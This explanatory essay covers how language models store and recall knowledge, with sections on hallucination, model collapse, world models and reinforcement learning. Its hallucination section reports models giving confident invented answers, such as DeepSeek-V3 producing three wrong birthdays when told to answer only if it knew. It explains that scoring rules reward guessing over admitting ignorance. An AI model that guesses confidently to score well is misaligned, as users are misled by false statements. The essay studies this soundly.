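Cyc's staff wrote this knowledge as statements in formal logic. Lenat (1995) gave examples such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. He thought even children's encyclopedias were unlikely to include such statements, because writers assume that readers already know them. By then the staff had put in 100 person-years of work and entered about a million statements by hand, according to *CYC*, Lenat's own review of the project.

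Lenat expected that once Cyc held enough knowledge, it would start learning by itself, by reading text and running experiments. This was an early version of the causal reading, and it didn't happen. In *Cyc*, the blogger Yuxi Liu estimates that after 40 years the project had accumulated 30 million rules and used $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence. The essay is also the source for the account of Lenat's earlier programs.

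Cyc did have some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes its work for banks, including one possible case of insider dealing. Cyc flagged the case because two people had once sat next to each other, and it had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

Liu's figures work out to 15,000 rules per person-year, or about 60 per working day, so speed was one problem. Relying on logic may have been another. In *Logic, Math and AI*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic. Cyc's failure is evidence against hand-written logic as a route to general intelligence, but much weaker evidence about knowledge that a machine acquires in another form.

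### How a network stores a fact

Pre-training needs nobody to enter facts one at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how it stores them by training models on biographies of invented people. One biography gives Anya Briar Forger's date of birth as October 2, 1996. A model learns this roughly as follows:

1. The program turns each token of the sentence into a list of numbers.
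2. The network's layers combine these lists. By the time the model has to predict the date, it is working with numbers that reflect both the name and the words "was born on".
3. The last layer turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. The researchers drew birth dates from 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities. A model that has learned only the format gives the right date a probability of about 1 in 67,200, so its total penalty for the date is about 11.1.
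4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the right date more likely.
5. Other sentences then shift many of the same parameters in other directions, which partly undoes the change. Each time the fact comes up again, training strengthens it.

After enough repetitions, the model reliably produces the date when given the name and the word "born." The network spreads what it learns over many parameters that also serve other facts, so an engineer couldn't look up the date in any single place. The model can still do more than recite the original sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, for example, could answer a question about Anya's birthday.

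*Retrieval* gives a model new information without changing its parameters. The system queries a search engine or a private collection of documents, adds the text it finds to the model's input, and has the model answer from that text. The system can therefore use this morning's news or a company's files, and it can show the user where an answer came from.

A model that can search the web still has to find the right page and read it correctly. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany tested this with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more. Web search cut the rate of false claims by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, from about 60% to 30%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. On the research questions, search cut the rate of invented references from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% of the claims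 still went beyond what the cited source supported.

Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, show a similar weakness. The start-up Oumi checked 4,326 of them and found 91% correct in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers. In one case the system found the right website, which listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a hall of fame member, but told the user there was no record of his membership. Google disputes the study, and Oumi checked the answers with an AI model, which can itself make mistakes.

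### How much fits

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit is enough to specify one of two equally likely options, so a date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. Each invented person in Allen-Zhu and Li's data had such a date, plus a birthplace, university, subject and employer, for a total of about 47 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li increased the number of people in the training data until the models could take in no more. Models of many sizes and designs levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, or roughly 23 parameters per person. Reaching that level took 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the models stored 1 bit per parameter.

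Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small models can store by training them on random strings of 64 tokens. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each token was drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a string contained no pattern to learn and carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

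The two figures are compatible, because a model may be able to store more bits of raw data than of facts it can use to answer questions. Neither figure is fixed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on another family of small transformers and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

A worked example shows what these numbers mean for a model with one trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, it can hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. The Epoch AI team's estimate for the indexed web was 510 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes per token. Suppose that good compression reduces each byte of text to one bit, which is in line with Claude Shannon's classic estimates for English. The web then needs

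510 trillion × 4 × 1 bit = 2,040 trillion bits,

which is about 570 times the model's capacity. All the books in Google's count, at the earlier guess of 16 trillion tokens, need 64 trillion bits, or 18 times its capacity. The calculation assumes that results from small models hold for enormous ones and that the model uses its parameters for nothing except storage. The second assumption is certainly too generous, since a useful model also needs grammar and much else.

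Facts take up far less room than the text that contains them. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model could hold more than 140 times as much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data. The paper also treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range. The gap between the two estimates probably comes partly from the many obscure entries in Wikidata and partly from the smaller number of repetitions.

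A very large model could plausibly hold the facts in a good reference library, but only a small fraction of the web's wording. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until they reach capacity, then rely more on patterns that many passages share. This finding does not settle whether such patterns amount to reasoning.

### Testing recall

Tests of recall use short questions, and the model may not search for answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. Leading models then scored below 50% on it. Its oddities included 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates and corrected wrong answers, leaving 1,000 questions, including one about the birth date of the Algerian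 artist Mohammed Racim.

The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. A model that attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 50 right has shares of 50% and 62.5%, for a score of 55.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result in September 2025, also 55.6. The researchers had removed questions that all the leading models could answer, so the score is a weak measure of how well models recall ordinary facts.

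Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test recall and caution together. Their 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering, and aim at a level where only an expert would know the answer. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The net score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions,

so declining to answer costs nothing. They also report a hallucination rate, from the usual name for a plausible falsehood that a model produces. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right.

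When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year after the launch, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, although that version left out questions that had become too easy. The table shows the published scores converted to shares of all questions, with some rounding.

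| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partly right or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but when it doesn't get one right, it gives a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer right but rarely gives a false answer. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. These are large gains in a year, but the best models still miss about a third of the questions, even though each has an answer in a published source.

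Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions vetted by experts, is harder to interpret as a test of knowledge. Artificial Analysis describes a revised version with 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning, so readers could not tell from an overall score whether a model lacked knowledge or reasoning.

### Why rare facts produce confident errors

Each time a fact appears in the training text, it has another chance to shape the model's parameters. A common fact may appear a million times on the web, while an obscure artist's birthday may appear only twice. Worthless text makes rare facts even harder to retain. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models that saw each fact 100 times kept only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With a marker in front of the useful text, similar to the name of a trusted website,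 they kept half as much as without the junk. A model may therefore fail to recall a fact that was in its training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a recall test whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, which the models had probably been trained on, yet many of the questions were hard for them.

Forgetting would do less harm if the model answered "I don't know" when it lacked a fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

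Their explanation has two parts, the first of which concerns pre-training. Kalai and colleagues consider the task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on that task, apart from small correction terms. A model can learn to sort correctly spelled words from misspelled ones because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not read about a person cannot distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones. Training on error-free text would not prevent such errors.

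They also derive a rule of thumb from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Similarly, a naturalist who has seen many species only once on a trip should suspect that many more remain unseen.

The second part is about why the errors survive later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than an honest "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses. If a wrong answer loses a point, as in AA-Omniscience, a guess with chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half.

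A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA fits this account. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* reports that o4-mini looked slightly more accurate than a small GPT-5 model but guessed much more often and was wrong 75% of the time. The low hallucination rates of late 2026 also fit, since they show that developers can train a model to decline to answer. They don't prove that scoring rules caused the hallucinations.

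The mathematics also has limits. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory counts a statement as true only if the source documents contain it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues instead define errors as falsehoods, but they assume that all the training text is true. They expect even more errors with real text, which contains many mistakes.

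### Getting at what nobody wrote down

Better recall cannot supply knowledge that nobody has recorded, so developers now pay people for it. Doctors, lawyers and programmers write sample answers, rank a model's attempts and draft marking schemes. An expert who has to explain why an answer is bad will often state something that textbooks leave out, which makes Collins's relational tacit knowledge explicit.

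A small amount of human feedback can change a model a great deal. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on examples and rankings from about 40 contractors. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. But the contractors mostly taught the model what a helpful answer looks like and added few facts.

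Developers also build simulated workplaces, with copies of the software and files that a worker would use and a program that scores the result. Practice there can teach a model steps that nobody wrote down. Pan and colleagues, in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), built 2,438 programming tasks from real projects. Training models on successful attempts at these tasks raised the share of problems the models solved on two separate tests by up to 19 percentage points. Programming suits this approach unusually well, because running the code shows whether it works.

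Office work is harder to score, and so far AI agents find it harder to do. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents search a client's tax records, look for problems the client may have missed and prepare the work. The pass mark was strict, at 95% of the marking scheme. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed in 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed in 4.8%. Tax law is public, so a shortage of legal text is unlikely to be the main problem. Surge sells training data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding gaps.

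Recordings of people at work capture actions that the workers could not easily describe, but a video shows what happened on the screen, not which keys the person pressed. *Video PreTraining* (2022), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, addressed this problem using the game Minecraft. The researchers paid contractors to play while software logged every key press, trained a model on about 2,000 hours of these logs to infer key presses from video, and used it to label 70,000 hours of online video. A second model that imitated the labelled video and then practised by reinforcement learning could make diamond tools, which take a skilled player more than 20 minutes. Practice without the video made almost no progress. A game is much simpler than a job, but the result shows that recordings can supply a starting point that trial and error alone may never find.

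Machines can learn physical skills from demonstrations, in which people steer a robot by remote control while the system records its camera images and movements. For *RT-1* (2022), Brohan and colleagues at Google collected about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months. The model carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of new ones. People had passed somatic knowledge to a machine without putting it into words. But collecting the demonstrations was slow, even though the robot mostly moved objects around a kitchen, and a robot with a different body might need new demonstrations.

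### Learning after release

People keep learning on the job, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. It therefore keeps what it picks up in a conversation only while the text remains in its *context window*, the stretch of text it can process at once.

Developers work around this with notes. In long programming sessions, earlier OpenAI systems summarised their work whenever the context window filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why an attempted repair had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier text. This should help it remember facts about a project, but it is much less clear whether notes can also give it the fluency a person gains from doing the same task many times.

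Updating a model's parameters would be closer to human learning, but new training changes the same numbers that hold the old knowledge. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding that training a finished model on new information can reduce false statements at first and then increase them. Developers mostly add knowledge by training a new version and use retrieval in the meantime.

### Training on machine-made text

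New language models will learn from a web that contains more and more text written by older ones. Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new copy on the previous one's output. Quality fell with each generation, and by the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

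When each model is trained only on text written by the previous one, rare knowledge disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the fact is missing from the next model's training data, and no later model in the sequence can recover it.

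Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't throw away the old text. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new text to everything collected before. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times the original. When the data accumulate, the error is at most the original multiplied by

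1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64,

however many generations follow. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the human text stayed in the mix.

This makes collapse look avoidable for knowledge already in the archives. Newer knowledge has less protection, because a fact first recorded in 2026 has no earlier human text behind it and may reach the next model mainly through machine-written summaries. To preserve it, developers need to find the original reports and tell them apart from the summaries.

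## Whether knowledge produces ability

Suppose a developer had a clean copy of everything people have ever recorded and a network big enough to learn from it. The machine would then hold the knowledge. The causal reading also claims that it would gain human abilities, which takes an argument. One version has four premises:

1. Human abilities produced the human record.
2. To predict the record well enough, a network needs a model of what produced it, including those abilities.
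3. A network with such a model can use the abilities itself.
4. Training on the record will make the network's predictions that good.

Human abilities produced the record, but some left much clearer traces than others. The score of a chess game lists the moves but not the reasons for them. An advice columnist's reply to a widow shows a good deal of emotional intelligence. A nurse who calms a patient by sitting down next to him usually leaves no record. A network trained to predict the record can learn only the abilities that affect what people record.

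### Prediction and compression

The best reason to think that good prediction requires a model comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. If the logarithm is to base 2, the pre-training penalty, −log *p*, is also the number of bits that an ideal code uses to record the token. That is 2 bits when *p* is 0.25 and about 0.15 when *p* is 0.9. A sender and a receiver with the same model can exchange a text in fewer bits if the model predicts it better, so learning to predict text is the same task as learning to compress it.

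In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, could compress images and audio. It compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the standard PNG format, and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the standard FLAC format. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far bigger than the files it compressed, but they do show that Chinchilla had learned more than facts about words.

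Learning a procedure can compress knowledge far more than memorising a list of answers. For example, there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. Each answer carries about 10 bits, so memorising them all takes about 8 million bits. That would fill more than two million parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, whereas a program for adding takes a few lines.

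Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, extended the point to detective novels in 2023. He argued that a model must understand the plot to predict the name the detective gives when announcing the murderer. But a reader could also do fairly well by picking the least suspicious character, because detective novels follow conventions. A prediction requires less understanding when shortcuts like this work well.

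### Models of boards and orbits

Researchers have tested this in simple artificial worlds, where they know exactly what a correct model would contain. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs by trapping them. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. They then trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the total. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it had not just memorised games.

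They also trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict the contents of each square from the numbers inside the Othello network. The probe's error rate was as low as 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on the same layer of an untrained network. When they edited those numbers so that the probe classified a disc as the other colour, they could steer the network towards moves legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using this information about the board to choose moves.

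Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network stored the board in a simpler form than the first probes had suggested, recording whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent rather than whether it was black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

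A network trained on Othello can hold the state of the board and still not rely on it when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained networks on the game and then gave them small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. They measured how often a network gave the same answer for two sequences of moves that led to the same position, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer scored 0.703 with pre-training and 0.708 without it. Pre-training raised the scores of the four other designs, but only to between 0.56 and 0.68. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board, many of the reconstructions were wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves, so the networks had often learned just enough of the board to predict the next move.

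Their experiment with planets is more striking. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. Newton's law says that the gravitational force between two bodies is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best described its output. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. In one, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. A comparison program that had the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

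Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training nothing marked neighbouring tokens as close together in space. The researchers used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. When the network then received the last 100 positions, it encoded the dimensions of an ellipse, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits, but when it received only the last two, it encoded the gravitational force almost exactly.

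Liu and colleagues showed that a general-purpose network can find Newton's law. They limited the network that encoded forces to two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. The network that encoded ellipses predicted orbits better, so selecting for prediction alone would have favoured the one without the law. This weakens the argument from prediction, because good prediction requires some model of the source, but that model may fall short of the explanation a scientist would want.

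Language models have one big advantage over the orbit networks, which were given only positions. The human record includes Newton's law and thousands of worked problems, so a language model doesn't have to discover what people have already explained.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Reading an explanation does not guarantee being able to use it. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". They trained models on made-up facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" (reproduced in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). The models could learn to complete such sentences, but when given the description, they were no better than chance at producing the name. Similarly, when asked about real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the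 parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

The training procedure explains much of this failure. Training on the sentence about Barrington makes a model more likely to produce the film's title after her name, but does not directly make it more likely to produce her name after the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the failure partly to the training objective. BERT, an older model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, did not show this failure in the tests reported in *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023).

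*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) defends the models by arguing that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". That may explain why models don't learn a general rule for reversing sentences, but the defense doesn't apply to the Barrington example, which is reversible. If she is the film's only director, the film's director is Barrington.

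The failure matters less in practice than it first appeared to. A model can usually reverse a fact that is in its input, so retrieval avoids the problem, and developers can add reversed statements to the training data. People also write about famous facts in both directions. The failure is most likely with rare facts, which people may have written down only once. People have a milder version of the same problem when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

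### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that no amount of text could teach a machine what words mean. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns. In time it predicts one islander's replies well enough to cut the cable and take his place.

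The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it, and the octopus can only send back the sort of praise that earlier inventions received. Finally, she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and its suggestions were useless.

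Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had overheard only two people chatting, while a model trained on the web has learned from safety leaflets, hunting stories and physics textbooks. Bender and Koller could point out that the advice still comes from people who knew what bears were, but it works anyway. Many models now also learn from pictures and from the results of their own actions, which the octopus couldn't do.

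The argument has held up poorly as a prediction about what training on text would let machines do. It is stronger as a claim about meaning. Like Searle's Chinese room, it concerns whether a system that uses words well thereby understands them.

### Libraries and learners

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans make a different objection in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered, and they think it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents in the making. On this view, a language model is more like a library than a person, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is as clever as a person.

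Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, had earlier tested one consequence with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), they asked people and language models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but a teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the models did so less often. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

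The comparison with print is useful for explaining where a model's information comes from and for thinking about its effects on society. It is less useful for ruling out ability. A language model can often find the fault in a program that somebody wrote this morning, which no library can do. A system could be both a cultural technology and a problem solver.

François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, accepts that machines can have impressive skills but denies that skill amounts to intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with, how much experience it has had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. With enough data, a developer can train a system to do well at almost any fixed task. A high score then reflects how much data the developer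 used, and the system may fail if the task changes slightly.

Language models look inefficient by this standard. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens amount to about 12 trillion words. A common estimate is that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so the model was trained on at least 120,000 times as many. One reply is that evolution gave the child a head start that the model had to make up with data. Another is that pre-training, though slow, may produce a model that learns quickly, because a trained model can pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its input.

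Kurzweil's prediction could come true even if machines learn inefficiently. A machine that needed an enormous amount of text to handle as wide a range of cases as people do would still have the ability. Chollet's distinction matters most where nobody can collect the data in advance, as with a new disease or a newly created job. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a similar view. In an interview published by CMSWire, he called learning "synonymous with intelligence" and said that a general system must be able to learn new knowledge in any domain.

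### Learning from experience

Even if a good enough predictor would have human abilities, training on records might never produce such a predictor. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that can improve a strong model. They also think imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently but cannot go beyond what people already know.

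Silver and Sutton imagine training a system on the human thought of different periods. A system trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, while one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might explain it by Newtonian mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making predictions about the world and finding that those predictions were wrong. Silver and Sutton want machines to do the same, by acting over long periods and learning from measured results such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks.

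Machines can learn to play games well without any record of human play. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat programs that were stronger than any person. AlphaProof, a later system for mathematics, combined human proofs with its own practice. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more, using a program to check them.

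Reinforcement learning has also changed language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the method became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026 partly because answers could be checked automatically. One of the clearest results comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a pre-trained model mainly for correct answers, with no human solutions to copy at that stage. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

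Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes hidden ones reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts gave the right answer. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the original models caught up and then solved more as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds.

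A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one in 90% of attempts but never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, its average rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the original model has a chance of

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

of solving each problem, while the reinforced one still solves only one of them. Training has made the model more dependable and narrowed what it can do. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence for a similar view, that this training adds little new knowledge and mostly activates or rearranges what the model already had.

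Counting a single success in many attempts may overstate the original model's ability, though. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a measure that also requires correct reasoning, and argues that reinforcement learning does encourage it.

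*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving small skills can create large ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem about 60% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. In practice, a person who reaches the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, cannot solve the problem.

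If reinforcement learning only brings out hidden abilities, those abilities must have come from pre-training on the human record, which supports the causal reading. The record deserves less credit to the extent that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. AlphaZero shows that practice can create abilities when the rules can score every attempt. Most other work is harder to score, and the Minecraft experiment showed that practice may achieve little without human examples to start from.

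### Training on the past

Hassabis has proposed a test of whether a machine can go beyond the knowledge it was trained on. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be AGI.

Einstein's theory of gravity is a well-chosen case because he did not have to wait for a new experiment. Astronomers had known since the 19th century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had also published some of his early ideas about gravity by 1911, so the training texts would contain hints.

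Developers have started to build the models that such a test needs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) announced a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. Its training set contains 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). That text already covers general relativity, so a test of talkie would have to use a later discovery, such as nuclear fission in 1938. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a cutoff early enough for a test on general relativity.

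Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. A reprinted book may have a modern introduction, or a library may have the wrong date for it. The developers of talkie used old-fashioned software to turn scanned pages into text, because newer AI models can slip modern facts into what they transcribe. *Time Machine Experiments* reports that simply telling a modern model to ignore what happened after a certain year does not reliably remove the later knowledge.

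To look for leaks in the 1913 model and others like it, researchers measured how well each one predicted descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Predictions got worse for later events, starting around the models' cutoff dates. This is encouraging but not conclusive. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports a similar check on a model of classical Chinese, using histories compiled after 1840. Predictions got worse for later years even in models of older text whose training data did not stop in 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the test work.

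Two other kinds of test don't require training a model on old books. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns known discoveries into puzzles without their usual terminology, though a model might still recognise a famous idea. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 using a discovery too recent to be in the model's training data, to see whether it asks the right questions. He worries that today's tests reward models for being like excellent students, when science needs people who doubt what everyone else has accepted.

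No model trained only on texts from 1911 or earlier is known to have derived general relativity. So far, this is weak evidence against the view that knowledge produces ability, because talkie's training set is less than 2% of the size of Llama 3's, and a small model may fail because it lacks general competence. A success with no later text in the training data would be much stronger evidence, since the model could not have drawn on the answer or on any experiment done after the cutoff.

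## Pattern recognition

People recognize a handwritten capital A even when it leans, shrinks or loses part of a stroke, because they rely on the features that stay constant. This is *perceptual recognition*, which people mostly do at a glance and without being able to explain how. People also find abstract rules, as when someone sees 2, 6, 18 and 54 and expects 162 next. Researchers test the two abilities separately, and machines reached human scores on well-known tests of them about ten years apart.

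### Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex

Kurzweil thinks pattern recognition underlies nearly all human thought. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he argues that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, contains about 300 million pattern recognisers that share one basic design. He gets this number by dividing roughly 30 billion neurons into groups of about 100.

The recognisers form a hierarchy. When someone reads the word "APPLE", low-level recognisers respond to single strokes, the next level combines strokes into letters, and a higher level combines letters into the word. Signals also travel down the hierarchy. If a smudge covers the last letter, the recogniser for "APPLE" responds to "APPL" and signals the recogniser for "E" to respond to weaker evidence than usual.

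The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that pattern recognition belongs to perception and cannot explain emotion, imagination or calculation. Gary Marcus wanted a working computer model as proof, and noted that similar programs had often performed poorly. In *The cortical column* (2005), the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams had already questioned how much the regular structure of the neocortex explains. Some squirrel monkeys have columns of cells in the visual cortex that favour one eye, while others lack them and apparently see just as well. This shows that a regular structure in the cortex need not have a function, though it doesn't refute Kurzweil, whose recognisers are much smaller than these columns.

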